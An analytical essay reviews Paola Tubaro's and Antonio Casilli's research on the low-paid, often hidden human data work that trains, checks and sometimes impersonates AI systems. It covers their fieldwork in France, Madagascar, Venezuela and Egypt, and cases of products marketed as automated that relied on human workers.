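# Paola Tubaro on automation claims and the human labor behind AI

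## Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and the study of work behind AI

Paola Tubaro is an economic sociologist who studies the human work that goes into artificial intelligence. Most research on AI and employment is about the technology's effects on people in other trades, such as drivers or accountants, but Tubaro examines how companies make AI and who does the repetitive part. Working largely with colleagues, she has concluded that companies have moved this work to poorly paid people whom the public rarely sees, rather than eliminating it with AI.

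Tubaro trained as an economist and gradually became a sociologist, according to *Professor Paola Tubaro*, a profile by ISRF, a foundation that has funded her research. She is a research professor at the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) and a member of CREST, an economics and statistics center at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. She usually uses social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. In her CREST self-description, *Paola TUBARO*, she lists the global production networks of the AI industry among her subjects. She co-founded the research group DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor) and the International Network on Digital Labor with Antonio Casilli, a sociology professor at the same institute. The international network grew out of a European one that Casilli and friends started in 2017.

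### How a voice assistant learns

Developers of assistants such as Alexa and Siri rely on examples because nobody can write a rule for every way of asking about the weather. Voices and accents differ, people word the question differently, and a washing machine may be running in the background. Tubaro describes the process in *Whose Intelligence is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), an essay in Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. People record themselves asking about the weather, in many voices and settings, and the software finds what the recordings have in common. It can then recognize the same request from a new speaker.

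Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) explain in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* why someone must also attach the right answer to each recording. In supervised learning, the most widely used family of methods when they wrote, the developer starts with a training set of pairs. Each pair has an input x, here a recording, and an output y, here a label such as "asks for the forecast". The algorithm looks for a function f that brings f(x) as close as possible to y across all the pairs. The developer then tries f on a separate test set to find out whether it handles new recordings or has only memorized the old ones. People usually supply the labels, and careless labeling makes f less reliable.

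Adding those labels is called annotation. People label pictures the same way, tagging thousands of photos as "dog" or "other" so that a self-driving car can eventually recognize a dog crossing the street. The work continues after the product goes on sale. In *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor*, Casilli (2024) describes people who check voice assistants' transcripts for mistakes. If a user with a strong accent asks for the weather in Lyon, a worker may have to compare what the user said with the transcript.

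Data work is the general term for paid human tasks that produce, label, check or correct the data and outputs of AI systems. Micro-work is data work in the form of short tasks, which a website distributes and a client pays for by the piece. Tubaro and her co-authors distinguish it from online freelancing and app-based delivery work. A client chooses a freelance designer by name to complete a whole project, whereas micro-workers are anonymous and interchangeable to the client. Micro-workers also differ from couriers because they do their work on a screen rather than on the street.

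Amazon popularized the format in the 2000s. Its catalog was full of duplicate listings, so it built an internal service through which employees could help clean them up. It then opened the service to outside clients, who post what the company calls Human Intelligence Tasks and typically pay a few cents for each. Amazon named the service Mechanical Turk, after a chess-playing automaton of 1770 that toured for 84 years with a human player inside. The company was just as open about the human labor in its slogan, "artificial artificial intelligence", which refers to sending people the tasks they can do more efficiently than computers. Many firms copied the idea, including Appen in Australia and Clickworker in Germany. Tubaro and colleagues observe that these platforms tend to present themselves to clients as sellers of AI services and to workers as a way to earn money online.

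When DiPLab began its first study, in France in 2017–2018, researchers knew a fair amount about Mechanical Turk but little about other platforms, even though few people outside the United States use Mechanical Turk. The team compiled an inventory of platforms active in France, interviewed three French clients and platform owners, and posted a 25-minute questionnaire as a paid task on a French platform, Foule Factory, which brought 908 complete responses. They studied AI companies, platforms and workers because each group could provide only part of the picture. AI companies know what they need but are often unwilling to disclose that they use human workers, while platforms know the market but need to impress clients and investors. Workers know the task but often not its purpose; one respondent did not understand why anyone wanted her to draw circles around tomatoes.

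This design works well for finding out what kinds of task exist, but poorly for estimating how much human work AI needs overall, because the workers all came from one platform in one country and the evidence on businesses comes from three interviews and a lot of publicity material. DiPLab has since broadened its research, and Casilli now counts more than 4,000 workers in over 30 countries.

### Waiting for robots

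Tubaro and Casilli both build on two ideas about automation that predate Casilli's 2019 book *En attendant les robots*. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word "heteromation" for arrangements in which the demand for human labor stays high while people work at the margins of a computer system that gets the credit. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described a "paradox of automation's last mile," in which technological progress keeps creating leftover tasks for humans. For example, if a company whose assistant understands French requests well wants to sell it in Quebec, someone must record and label the local accents.

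If Gray and Suri are right about the paradox, machines can take over any particular kind of annotation without ending the need for people, because new tasks left for people turn up elsewhere. The automation of one task is therefore no evidence against their claim, but a long period in which machines absorbed the old tasks and few new ones appeared would count against it.

Casilli developed these ideas into a general account of work in his book, published in English in 2025 as *Waiting for Robots*. The title alludes to Samuel Beckett's play about two men who wait for someone who never comes. Sofritti (2021), reviewing the book for an Italian journal, identifies its central thesis as the disappointment of a "messianic" hope that automation will abolish human labor. Instead, work is cut into small pieces, much as in Frederick Taylor's factory methods.

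Casilli's clearest account of how the promise of automation changes jobs, even as it keeps failing, is in a handbook chapter, *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2024). Companies split occupations into separate tasks and record the results as data. The tasks that are easiest to describe become candidates for software. The rest of the work remains, but because companies sell the result as automated, the people who do it look like a stopgap until the machines are ready. Investors hear about ambitious automation programs while the firm saves money on cheaper labor. Casilli sums this up in a line from his book, "the reality is that humans steal the jobs of robots," which he reproduces in *Review of My Book “Waiting for Robots” in the MIT Technology Review*.

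Casilli also argues in the chapter that an occupation's chores are harder to automate than the rest of its work, because they depend on context and common sense. He calls these chores "inconspicuous production," a phrase the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman used in 1970 for the tasks that every occupation contains and nobody notices, such as a lawyer's filing as opposed to an appearance in court. Lieberman expected machines to take them over. Casilli's example, from a 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, is that such a model will do better with the natural logarithm of pi than with the question of how many feet fit in a shoe. Current models can cope with such questions, so the claim that chores resist automation needs better support than this example.

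Casilli's criticism of forecasts of mass job loss has held up better, though not entirely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US employment was exposed to automation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models would affect 80 percent of the US workforce to some extent and about 19 percent more heavily. Casilli objects that both teams break a job into tasks, count the ones a computer could do and treat the job as replaceable once the count passes a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Tasks that nobody thought to list are left out. This is a fair criticism of the method, but Casilli reads the 47 percent figure as a prediction of jobs lost by 2030, when both papers estimated only how much work the technology could in principle affect.

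Casilli also points to employment since then. In *The myth of automation*, a 2025 interview for the WageIndicator Foundation, he told Arets that global unemployment had not risen despite a pandemic and much else, and that people were working more than ever. According to Publishers Weekly's *Waiting for Robots*, he also cites in the book the low unemployment of heavily automated countries such as Japan and South Korea. These figures count against predictions of the end of work. They are weak evidence on whether machines displace particular workers, because someone who loses a good job to software and takes a worse one still counts as employed. Casilli should agree, since he expects work to get worse.

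Reviewers received the English edition warmly, and Casilli (2025) collects their reviews in *My New Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Is Out Now*. The reviewer in *Nature* compared AI to the small lifts that carried food to Thomas Jefferson's dinner guests, which seemed to run by themselves but were worked by enslaved staff in the basement. *Science* praised the book as a substantial contribution, and *Publishers Weekly* called it a "feisty manifesto", which is also fair. Authors pick the kindest excerpts, however, and favorable reviews don't test the book's thesis. Later work by other scholars is perhaps a better sign of its influence. La Vie des idées (2025) reviewed a French book that extends Casilli's argument to a new working class in digital services and logistics.

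### The thesis as it stands in 2026

Casilli has not changed his mind since the arrival of ChatGPT. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, he called data workers "today's factory workers" and said that they train AI, verify its results and sometimes stand in for it. He insists that they are hidden rather than invisible, because anyone who goes to Madagascar or Kenya can meet them and AI companies keep them out of sight. In another interview, Polytechnique Insights' *Behind every algorithm*, he disputes the suggestion that larger models now need highly qualified tutors instead of clickworkers. He says that companies have recruited some specialists, but that these remain a small minority whom they show off to investors.

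Casilli's numbers deserve more caution than his interviewers give them. He says there were probably 160 million workers in 2021 and that there are more today. He also says he is "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's range, which runs from somewhere above 100 million to over 400 million. Both figures cover many kinds of online gig work, and nobody seems to know how many of these workers do data work for AI.

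Casilli's statements of the thesis also vary in strength. In the 2024 interview he says that the need for human labor grows as the use of AI progresses. He tells Arets that data work will remain necessary for as long as people develop AI. In the handbook chapter he writes only that complete automation "may be an unattainable goal". The first claim could be false even if the other two are true, because human work could remain necessary forever and still shrink to a fraction of its present size.

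### Paid workers and unpaid users

Tubaro agrees with most of this. She and Casilli have published together for years. In their latest joint chapter, published in *What is AI Doing to Job Quality?*, Casilli and Tubaro (2026) describe AI production as the work of a steeply stratified global workforce, with engineers at one end and hidden data workers at the other. They connect it to the "fissured workplace", in which companies contract work out but keep control of how it gets done.

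Tubaro and Casilli differ in how much they count as labor. Casilli's theory covers nearly everyone with a phone. He draws on feminist writing about unpaid housework and on the media theorist Dallas Smythe, who argued in the 1970s that television audiences work for advertisers by watching. By the same reasoning, a person who picks out traffic lights to get past a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, is annotating images for Google without pay. In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, Casilli (2025) puts gig work, data work and social media work on one continuum. He was responding to Uber's announcement in October 2025 that its drivers could earn money between rides by doing small data tasks, such as uploading photos to train AI models. Casilli argues that only the pay was new, since Uber had been collecting data from its drivers for years.

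Tubaro's own writing focuses on paid workers, however low their pay. Her Global Dialogue essay is entirely about piecework, and CREST's *Paola Tubaro Sheds Light on the Invisible Workforce Behind AI* reports that her talk in Buenos Aires was also about micro-workers, whom she called "neo-laborers of the algorithm". In the 2020 paper, Tubaro and colleagues ask researchers to "decouple" micro-work from other platform labor, arguing that much of the other labor is not necessarily tied to AI production. Casilli co-wrote that paper, so the two collaborators differ in emphasis rather than disagree.

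Casilli and Tubaro propose different remedies. Casilli wants to tax what technology companies earn from user data and use the revenue to fund a universal digital income, which makes sense if every user is a worker. Tubaro wants platforms to offer more transparency and better support, and policymakers and unions to create new protections for people in irregular work.

This difference also affects what evidence could prove either of them wrong. Chatbots learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons and that companies later scraped from the web. Under Casilli's definition, all those writers are laborers, so AI depends on human labor almost by definition, and it is hard to say what evidence could show otherwise. Tubaro's narrower claim would be wrong if AI companies stopped paying people to record, label and check things and their products kept improving.

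## Tubaro's case that AI will go on needing human workers

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, the 2020 paper Tubaro wrote with Casilli and Marion Coville, gives her fullest reasons for expecting those payments to continue. The three researchers wanted to know which micro-tasks only fill a temporary gap and which meet a structural need, meaning a need for human work that lasts as long as developers build AI the way they do now. The answer matters to governments because short-term measures will do if micro-work is about to disappear, but if it is here to stay, someone has to rethink the terms on which people do it.

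Carmakers are among the largest buyers of micro-work. In *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry*, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) concluded that the industry's need for it was structural and would continue as the industry developed. The 2020 paper makes the same claim about machine learning in general.

### Expectations rather than hypotheses

The three researchers began their French fieldwork expecting that micro-workers produce and label the data from which models learn, and that the industry will go on needing these workers. They say they treated these expectations as hunches to fill out or revise as the evidence came in, rather than as hypotheses to test.

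The paper uses only one question from the Foule Factory questionnaire, an open one that asked people to describe the last task they had done on the platform. The researchers coded the answers independently, compared their categories and looked for patterns rather than percentages. They also invited 72 respondents to follow-up interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. In further interviews of up to two hours, they spoke to 14 French people who worked through international platforms such as Appen, and to three African workers who did tasks for French clients through IsAHit, a Paris platform.

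Tubaro and her coauthors expected to find one role for micro-workers but found three. The interviews are decent evidence of what people were doing in 2017 and 2018, but the claim that AI will go on needing human workers rests mostly on reasoning about how machine learning works.

### Preparation, verification and impersonation

Tubaro and colleagues use "AI preparation" to mean making and annotating data before a developer trains a model. They doubt that recording voices for assistants will change much, because developers will still need many local speakers to get enough variety.

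Annotation was common too. In one task, workers circled tomatoes and tagged other vegetables in photos of salads. M., a 30-year-old teacher who did micro-work in her spare time, understood that the client was developing a nutrition app. She thought the task silly but the pay adequate for so little effort. D., who was 25 and unemployed, saw no point in it, though she supposed it must be useful to someone. Almost a fifth of respondents had removed identifying details from CVs and marked where the name, birth date and address had been. The authors infer that a client wanted to train recruitment software to recognize the layout of a CV, which seems likely, though no client confirmed it.

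AI verification is checking and correcting the outputs of a system already in use. J. spent six months checking transcripts for the French version of a large technology company's voice assistant. Most recordings lasted between 3 and 15 seconds. She corrected every recognition error and spelling mistake, and tagged any noise that might explain why the software had recognized one sentence and not another. Users did not know that she was listening, and J. deplored the breach of their privacy. In the slides for her talk *Sélectionné.e par une IA ?*, Tubaro (2019) quotes a worker who did the same job on Microsoft's assistant Cortana. The worker heard one user ask for tomorrow's weather and another whisper a request for pornography.

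J.'s work resembles preparation because her corrections helped engineers retrain the assistant, but the product was already on the market. Other workers scored how well a search engine's results matched the request. The three African interviewees checked text that software had extracted from scanned documents, such as invoices, and filled in the gaps.

In AI impersonation, people do all or part of a task that users believe an algorithm does. They may stand in for software that nobody has written yet, or take over when existing software cannot handle a case.

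Tubaro and colleagues present the roles as points on a continuum. Someone who corrects an error while the user waits is both verifying and impersonating. They also found work that fits none of the three roles, which they suggest calling "AI disruption". In click farms, for example, workers are paid to "like" the pages of brands or politicians, which distorts the popularity scores that search engines rely on. The unclear boundaries between the roles barely weaken the argument, which requires only that each role exists, but they would make it very hard to count the workers in each.

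### From three roles to a lasting need

Tubaro and colleagues expect demand for new data to continue because the circumstances in which people use a product keep changing. A., another interviewee, checked terrorist videos for 30 hours a week after the attacks of 2015 and 2016, when clients "were panicking". Software can remove some banned material by itself, but when a new type appears, people have to label examples of it before the software can learn to catch it. The researchers conclude that a company will never reach a point where it can stop collecting data.

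They anticipate the objection that developers will find ways for AI to learn without labels. In unsupervised learning, an algorithm looks for structure in data that has no answers attached, such as groups of customers with similar habits. The authors thought unsupervised learning was unlikely to replace supervised learning, because there are many tasks it cannot do. They also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, suited only special domains such as games, where a computer can simulate the data. That second judgment is now out of date, because developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models.

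Their main answer to the objection doesn't depend on it, though. Whatever method a developer uses, someone has to check that the outputs are right, and the amount of checking grows as companies sell AI products to more varied users. Discovering this verification work strengthened their case. If they had looked only at preparation, they write, they might have thought that AI needed people only in its early stages.

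Outputs need checking, but a second program might do part of that work instead of a person. The paper's closest reply to this objection is its remark that unsupervised learning leaves no objective standard for judging the result. If so, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, but deciding that once takes far less labor than checking millions of answers.

Even with careful preparation and verification, a company's software will fail on some requests, and a person has to impersonate it if the customer is to get an answer. Each request completed this way can also become an example for the next round of training. The software may then handle that case alone, but the company meets new failures as it takes on new problems. Tubaro and her co-authors therefore regard impersonation as a permanent part of the system, not merely a trick that weak start-ups use to survive.

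Finally, machine learning requires powerful hardware, expensive scientists and good data, so a company may find it cheaper to cut the job into small tasks and pay people to do them. It will do so whenever a person costs less per task than a machine, even if the machine could do the task well. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) adds a reason why people cost so little. Many data workers in Argentina rely on a main job for their security, and many in Madagascar live with their parents, so other employers and families bear part of the cost of AI labor. She considers this unsustainable. If AI companies had to pay the full cost, human work would lose some of its price advantage over machines.

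The argument about cost is also the only one of the four that would still hold if a machine could do everything a data worker does. The others assume that some labeling, checking or rescuing will always require a person. But if computing became cheap enough, the cost comparison would favor machines instead.

### From boxes to pixels

Tubaro and colleagues use the history of image annotation to argue that as software improves, the work people do changes but does not end. By the time they wrote, computers could tell a dog from another animal, a task that had seemed insurmountable a few years earlier. Clients had begun to ask people for finer distinctions instead.

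A worker who draws a bounding box puts a rectangle around an object, such as a car in a street scene. The rectangle inevitably takes in some road and sky. In semantic segmentation, the worker assigns every pixel to a part of the scene, so the car's outline is exact. Developers want this precision for medical images and self-driving cars, where a rough outline may not be safe enough. Segmentation also costs much more. A simple category label sold for one or two cents, a bounding box for less than ten cents, and a segmented image for a few dollars.

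Workers could not do pixel-level work at scale with ordinary drawing software, so platforms competed to build tools that use machine learning. One such tool draws a rough line around each car for the worker to adjust. With another, people label part of a collection and an algorithm learns from those labels to label the rest. Figure Eight, a platform that Appen later bought, used computers to complete high-confidence items and sent the doubtful ones to people. A specialist quoted on the blog of Lionbridge, another platform, guessed that pixel-level outlines would become the norm and that boxes might disappear.

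The example is good, but it is only one episode, and much of the authors' information about it comes from companies that sell annotation, as does much of their evidence of growth. Lukas Biewald, Figure Eight's founder, recalled that customers who took up deep learning asked for tens of millions of rows of data from the start. Cognilytica, an industry think tank, put the market for generating and annotating data at over $500 million in 2018 and forecast $1.2 billion by 2023. These market figures measure spending rather than hours of human work. When a client switches from one-cent labels to segmented images, spending can rise sharply while the number of labels falls. The same spending may also represent fewer hours as software draws more of each outline.

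### The conditions the authors attach

Near the end of the paper, the authors state that their conclusions hold only while AI rests on statistical learning, in which software infers patterns from data. Some of their earlier sentences sound more absolute, such as the claim that verification "will always have to be performed". A return to symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, or a new approach might change the balance between people and machines. The authors also assume that enthusiasm for AI continues. If investors withdrew their money, demand for all three roles might fall sharply.

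They also allow that the work may not stay "micro". Segmenting an image takes longer and demands more skill than drawing a box, and some data-work suppliers hire employees, mostly in emerging economies, instead of posting tasks on a platform. This concession is sensible, since the Mechanical Turk format is unlikely to last forever, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute. All the micro-work platforms could close, and the structural need would still exist if companies employed people elsewhere to check outputs.

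AI could go on needing human workers without needing badly paid ones, however. If machines took over the simple labeling and companies paid a few well-qualified experts to do the remaining checks, Tubaro and colleagues would still be right that AI needs people, but their worries about poverty and insecurity would apply to far fewer workers. Their economic argument, that companies use people because they cost little, links the need for workers to their low pay.

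### What becomes of the work

The authors conclude that AI is "not the end of human labour" but is stripping work of the quality, meaning and social status it acquired over time. D.'s puzzlement over the tomatoes is a small example of lost meaning. J. listened to strangers' private conversations, and A. spent weeks with videos described in the paper as "monstrous", though A. claimed to have found ways not to be affected.

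This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They don't study working conditions in detail and rely on other research for low pay and missing social protection. They also draw conclusions about human labor as a whole from a study of micro-workers, most of whose tasks did not exist before machine learning. Such tasks can be bad work without having made anyone else's job worse.

Tubaro has since changed her description of the workers more than her view that AI needs them. In 2019, she and Casilli called the contribution of micro-workers "little-qualified". In her later article *Learners in the loop*, she reports that they are highly educated, use significant and sometimes advanced skills, and learn alongside the machines, but that others don't recognize the value of their knowledge.

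She has also argued that these workers affect whom an algorithm treats unfairly. Tubaro began the 2019 talk with a program from the 1980s that helped to sort about 2,500 medical school applicants a year. It matched the choices of human selectors in 90 to 95 percent of cases and reproduced their prejudice against women and ethnic minorities. With machine learning, she pointed out, bias can also enter through the people in the loop, who choose the labels for a picture, whose voices to record and whose conversations to check. Tubaro (2024) returned to the subject in *Algorithms, inequalities, and the 'humans-in-the-loop'*, a chapter for a French book on what escapes artificial intelligence. The risk of bias gives companies a reason to care about data workers even if they are indifferent to the workers' pay and conditions, but it does not show that AI will always need such workers.

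### The argument since ChatGPT

Tubaro has continued to use the three roles since chatbots arrived. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) apply them to the language model behind ChatGPT as well as to self-driving cars and voice assistants. They find it ironic that data work undercuts gloomy predictions of job destruction by creating jobs that are low-paid and insecure.

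In her 2025 article on AI's "dual footprint", Tubaro broadens verification to include red teaming, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Red teaming supports an argument about permanence better than the transcripts do, because testers have to think up attacks that the developer did not foresee. It is also further from micro-work, because inventing an attack takes more than a few seconds of attention. Her other example is content moderation, where people train the filters, check their decisions and step in when they fail, so one occupation combines all three roles.

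Tubaro argues in the article that AI is more labor-intensive than talk of automation suggests, that it is becoming more so, and that demand for data work shows no sign of falling. She cites Grand View Research, a market research firm, which valued the market at $3.77 billion in 2024 and expects it to reach $17.10 billion by 2030. If the firm counted the same things as Cognilytica, which is not certain, the market has outgrown the forecast in the 2020 paper. These figures are again sums of money, and the 2030 figure is a prediction. Tubaro also notes that official statistics do not define AI or data work well enough to make them easy to measure, which weakens her claim about demand as much as it would weaken the opposite claim.

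Some of her examples are out of date. In an abstract for a seminar talk, *Intervenants séance 2/6*, she lists labeling images, sorting items and transcribing audio as tasks that are hard to automate but essential to AI. Software now does much of all three. This is consistent with her argument, because she expects new tasks to replace those that machines take over, but the list no longer helps persuade anyone who doubts her argument.

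In *The micro-workers behind artificial intelligence*, Torres-Cierpe, Tubaro and Casilli (2026) call micro-workers "co-producers of value" and ask regulators to recognize their active part in making AI. In their chapter of the same year, Casilli and Tubaro also consider people who use AI at work. They object that debate about AI and labor concentrates on job losses and neglects its effects on the jobs that remain. They find that employers who introduce AI often make work more intense, watch their staff more closely and leave them less freedom to decide how to do the job. Workers increasingly juggle many fragmented tasks, a pattern the two call a "regime of dispersion". The loss of job quality that Tubaro and colleagues described in 2020 would then extend well beyond micro-workers.

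## Where the work goes and why the public does not see it

Companies that make AI mostly buy data work from platforms or contractors, often in poorer countries, and rarely employ their own data workers. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) study this work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. They added 92 interviews to the 908 French questionnaires from Foule Factory. In Madagascar, they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers), and spent time inside four data companies. For Venezuela, they drew on a survey of 2,428 people across Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America, and interviewed 58 of the respondents. They also spoke to managers at three companies in Cairo. The fieldwork ended in 2022, so the paper describes the trade before ChatGPT.

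### France, Madagascar and Venezuela

Most of the French workers work alone at home through a website. Just over two thirds have another job, and few do data work full time because the pay is too low and erratic to live on in France. Many companies can stand between a worker and the client. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The assistant belonged to an American company, which used a Chinese platform. The platform posted the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the work day to day. Tubaro and colleagues call such arrangements "deep labour", after the many layers of a deep learning network.

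In Madagascar, internet connections cost too much for many people to work from home. Small companies with offices do the work instead, mainly for French clients, much as call centers did before them. Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet, two members of the team, write in The Conversation that French digital businesses have been setting up there since the early 1990s, in tax-free zones created in 1989 for textiles. Of the 48 companies that sell digital services in these zones, French people own 26 and Malagasy people nine. The workers have employment contracts, office computers and colleagues, but the contracts are often short and wages have not kept up with inflation. Some people with good reputations on international platforms also collect tasks informally and share them among relatives and friends in living rooms or cybercafés.

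Venezuelans work through international platforms because these pay in hard currency and local wages no longer cover the cost of food. Power cuts, slow connections and old computers keep them out of better-paid tasks. Some solve captcha puzzles, usually for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds a puzzle, a thousand would take nearly three hours, so even the top rate comes to little more than 50 cents an hour. The buyer may be a hacker who needs people to solve the puzzle before sending in bots. Another task pays $3 to $5 for a set of selfies to train face recognition, and workers worry about how else their pictures will be used.

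One platform limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects, partly to keep the workforce varied and because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems to the workers' equipment rather than the workers themselves. Workers wrote scripts to get around the quota, and they freely share such tricks with one another.

Which arrangement a company chooses depends partly on the task. Recording a voice or tagging a photo requires no knowledge of the client's business, so companies can leave such preparation to strangers on a platform. Verification often exposes confidential material, and impersonation may look like fraud or a broken product if it is discovered. Tubaro and colleagues found that for these roles companies tend to rely on contractors, who can offer workers steadier employment in return for discretion. Surveys of platform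 workers will therefore tend to miss the people companies most want to keep hidden.

The main conclusion of Tubaro and colleagues' study is that data workers do badly because they are outside the lead firm, the company that makes and sells the AI, and so have no claim on its money, whatever their legal status. Earlier research had mostly blamed the lack of an employment contract, as critics of Uber do, but Malagasy workers have contracts and are still poorly paid and insecure.

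The Madagascar case is good evidence that a contract is not enough, but weaker evidence for the authors' preferred explanation. They expected this result from the outset, based on earlier theory about outsourcing, and they acknowledge that case studies are not well suited to testing causes. Pay may be low in Antananarivo mainly because all pay is low there; data workers earn about as much as others in the local outsourcing sector. A comparison with people who do the same tasks on a lead firm's payroll would help separate the two explanations, but the study includes no such group.

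### Who the workers are and what they earn

Tubaro's team has asked similar questions in several countries. The French figure for main income comes from Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. The other figures below come from Tubaro's Global Dialogue essay on the French survey, the Latin American comparison by Tubaro and colleagues, and a report by Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), *Data Work in Egypt*, which Casilli and Tubaro co-wrote.

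| Country, year of survey and responses | Women | University degree | Data work is main income | Average monthly earnings from data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 (908) | just over half | over 40% | under a third | about €21 |
| Argentina, 2021–22 (220) | 30% | 41% | 31% | $83 |
| Brazil, 2023 (477) | 64% | 43% | 34% | $112 |
| Venezuela, 2021–22 (214) | 36% | 63% | 75% | $70 |
| Egypt, 2024 (639) | 24% | 70% | not comparable | $59 |

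In every country, the workers are well educated for what they do, but otherwise they differ a good deal. In France and Brazil, many are mothers who fit tasks around childcare and a part-time job, or who have no other job. Over 20 percent of the French workers live below the poverty line, compared with less than 10 percent of the French population. In Venezuela, the typical worker is a young man, often with a degree in engineering or computing, who spends his earnings on necessities. Most Argentine workers treat data work as a sideline, and 55 percent save what they earn because dollars hold their value better than pesos.

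The French average is low because many people log in only occasionally, while a few earn €1,500 to €2,000 a month. In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues stress that the average of $59 a month is well under half the minimum wage of about $147. But their respondents worked an average of only 12.3 hours a week and, by the report's estimate, earned $1.22 an hour, slightly above the $1.01 it gives as the Egyptian average. Three in four nevertheless said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, and nearly half had earned under $30 in the previous month. These figures suggest that the shortage of tasks and unstable monthly income are more of a problem than the hourly rate.

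Nobody knows how representative these samples are, because the researchers recruited most respondents by posting the questionnaire as a paid task. Such a survey would miss full-time office workers in Madagascar, who mostly earned €96 to €126 a month according to Le Ludec and Cornet, while their supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. The Egyptian survey shows that low-paid piecework continued well after ChatGPT appeared, but one survey can't show whether it had increased or decreased.

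### Why companies keep the workers out of sight

In *Artificial Intelligence and Man*, an interview for the French collective Ouishare, Tubaro explains that companies that sell AI want customers to believe in fully automated algorithms because this makes the company look technologically powerful. The interview is undated but mentions Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020. Admitting to human help would be especially embarrassing for makers of voice assistants, whose users think only a machine is listening. The terms of use mention that the company may use conversations to improve the service but are vague about how.

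AI companies may not know much about the workers either. Tubaro says data vendors sell them a "complete package" without specifying who processed the data, for how much pay or in what conditions. She also sees a financial motive for not regarding the tasks as work, because companies then don't have to follow labor law, and even cheap labor becomes expensive when they need huge amounts of data.

The workers themselves often don't know what they are contributing to. In the French study, Tubaro and colleagues came across a task known as "motocross", in which people picked out tracks in photographs and noted whether the ground was sand, pebbles or road. Some thought it was for a video game, and others thought someone was counting racetracks. Tubaro told Ouishare that a few people her team met did not realize that what they were doing was work. They had only dealt with a website, never with a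 client's staff, and they had no place to meet and compare notes, as couriers can outside restaurants.

Much of this secrecy is ordinary. Few people know who sewed their shirt, and clothing brands also use subcontractors to keep their distance from labor law. But clothing brands don't advertise their shirts as made without workers, whereas AI customers are often paying partly for the absence of people. Disclosure can therefore damage the product as well as the brand, which makes Tubaro's point about image the strongest of her reasons. It also means we should expect the most secrecy where workers impersonate AI. Platforms advertise annotation openly but say much less about impersonation, which Tubaro and colleagues think they arrange with clients privately.

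### Products sold as automatic

In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli describe a French start-up under the pseudonym AIView. Its software connects to a shop's existing cameras and promises to alert staff when someone steals. The company's website said that the algorithm detects "gestures associated with theft" in real time. But workers in Antananarivo described watching clips of six to eight seconds from the shops, with less than a minute to spot a theft, in shifts that covered nights and weekends. Their labels triggered the alerts. One worker explained that after seeing a child break a bottle, he or she would mark the clip as suspicious and the supermarket's employees would respond.

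The researchers concluded that these people were acting as remote security guards. They suspected that the algorithm only detected human figures and could not tell a thief from a shopper putting away a phone. They inferred this from what workers said about their tasks in 2021 and early 2022, and did not test the software. The workers also labeled stored clips and checked one another's labels, so the start-up may still have been developing the automation it claimed to have.

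Human help of this kind may be a fraud, a backup that the company admits to, or a temporary way of getting started. The scheduling assistant Julie Desk, which arranged meetings by email, combined the last two. Tubaro and colleagues recount how its French founders answered every request by hand for eight months to learn what people ask for before anyone wrote the software. Afterwards the software got about 80 percent right, people corrected the rest, and an operator approved every reply before it went out. The founders explained this on the company's blog and thought it was good news because it would create jobs for "AI trainers".

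Google Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables, is harder to classify. The New York Times reported in May 2019 that people placed up to a quarter of the calls. Tubaro and colleagues grant that this looks like deception but, citing Google's research blog, treat the human calls as a way to train the assistant gradually. Knowing whether such help is temporary requires tracking the human share over time. Julie Desk's founders reported that theirs fell, though not to zero, but for Duplex there is only the 2019 figure.

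Le Ludec and colleagues also studied a product whose human labor is less hidden, a canteen checkout that recognizes the food on a tray. Another French start-up makes it with help from the same contractor in Madagascar. When the software can't identify a dish with confidence, it offers the diner three choices, and a canteen employee steps in if that fails. Everyone at the till can see the employee helping, but not the Malagasy workers who label new dishes for the software.

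The best-documented allegation of fraud concerns Nate, an American shopping app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised $40 million by promising that the app could autonomously complete purchases on any shopping site, according to Combs (2025). In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports that the indictment put the app's automation rate at "effectively zero". The US Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly hid this from most of his employees by restricting access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and calling the rate a trade secret. In 2021 he had engineers build what he called "dumb bots" to handle some of the purchases. These are the prosecutors' claims, not a court's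 findings. The charges concern deceiving investors, not his treatment of the contractors.

Workers can be hidden without impersonating AI. In Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist describes tracing the suppliers of many French AI companies to Madagascar. The journalist met people there who had annotated data for Veesion, a French seller of theft-detection software, but does not report that they stood in for the software. Chatbots also depend on hidden preparation. Before a model can learn to write autopsy reports, for example, people must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images, according to The Star's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (2025).

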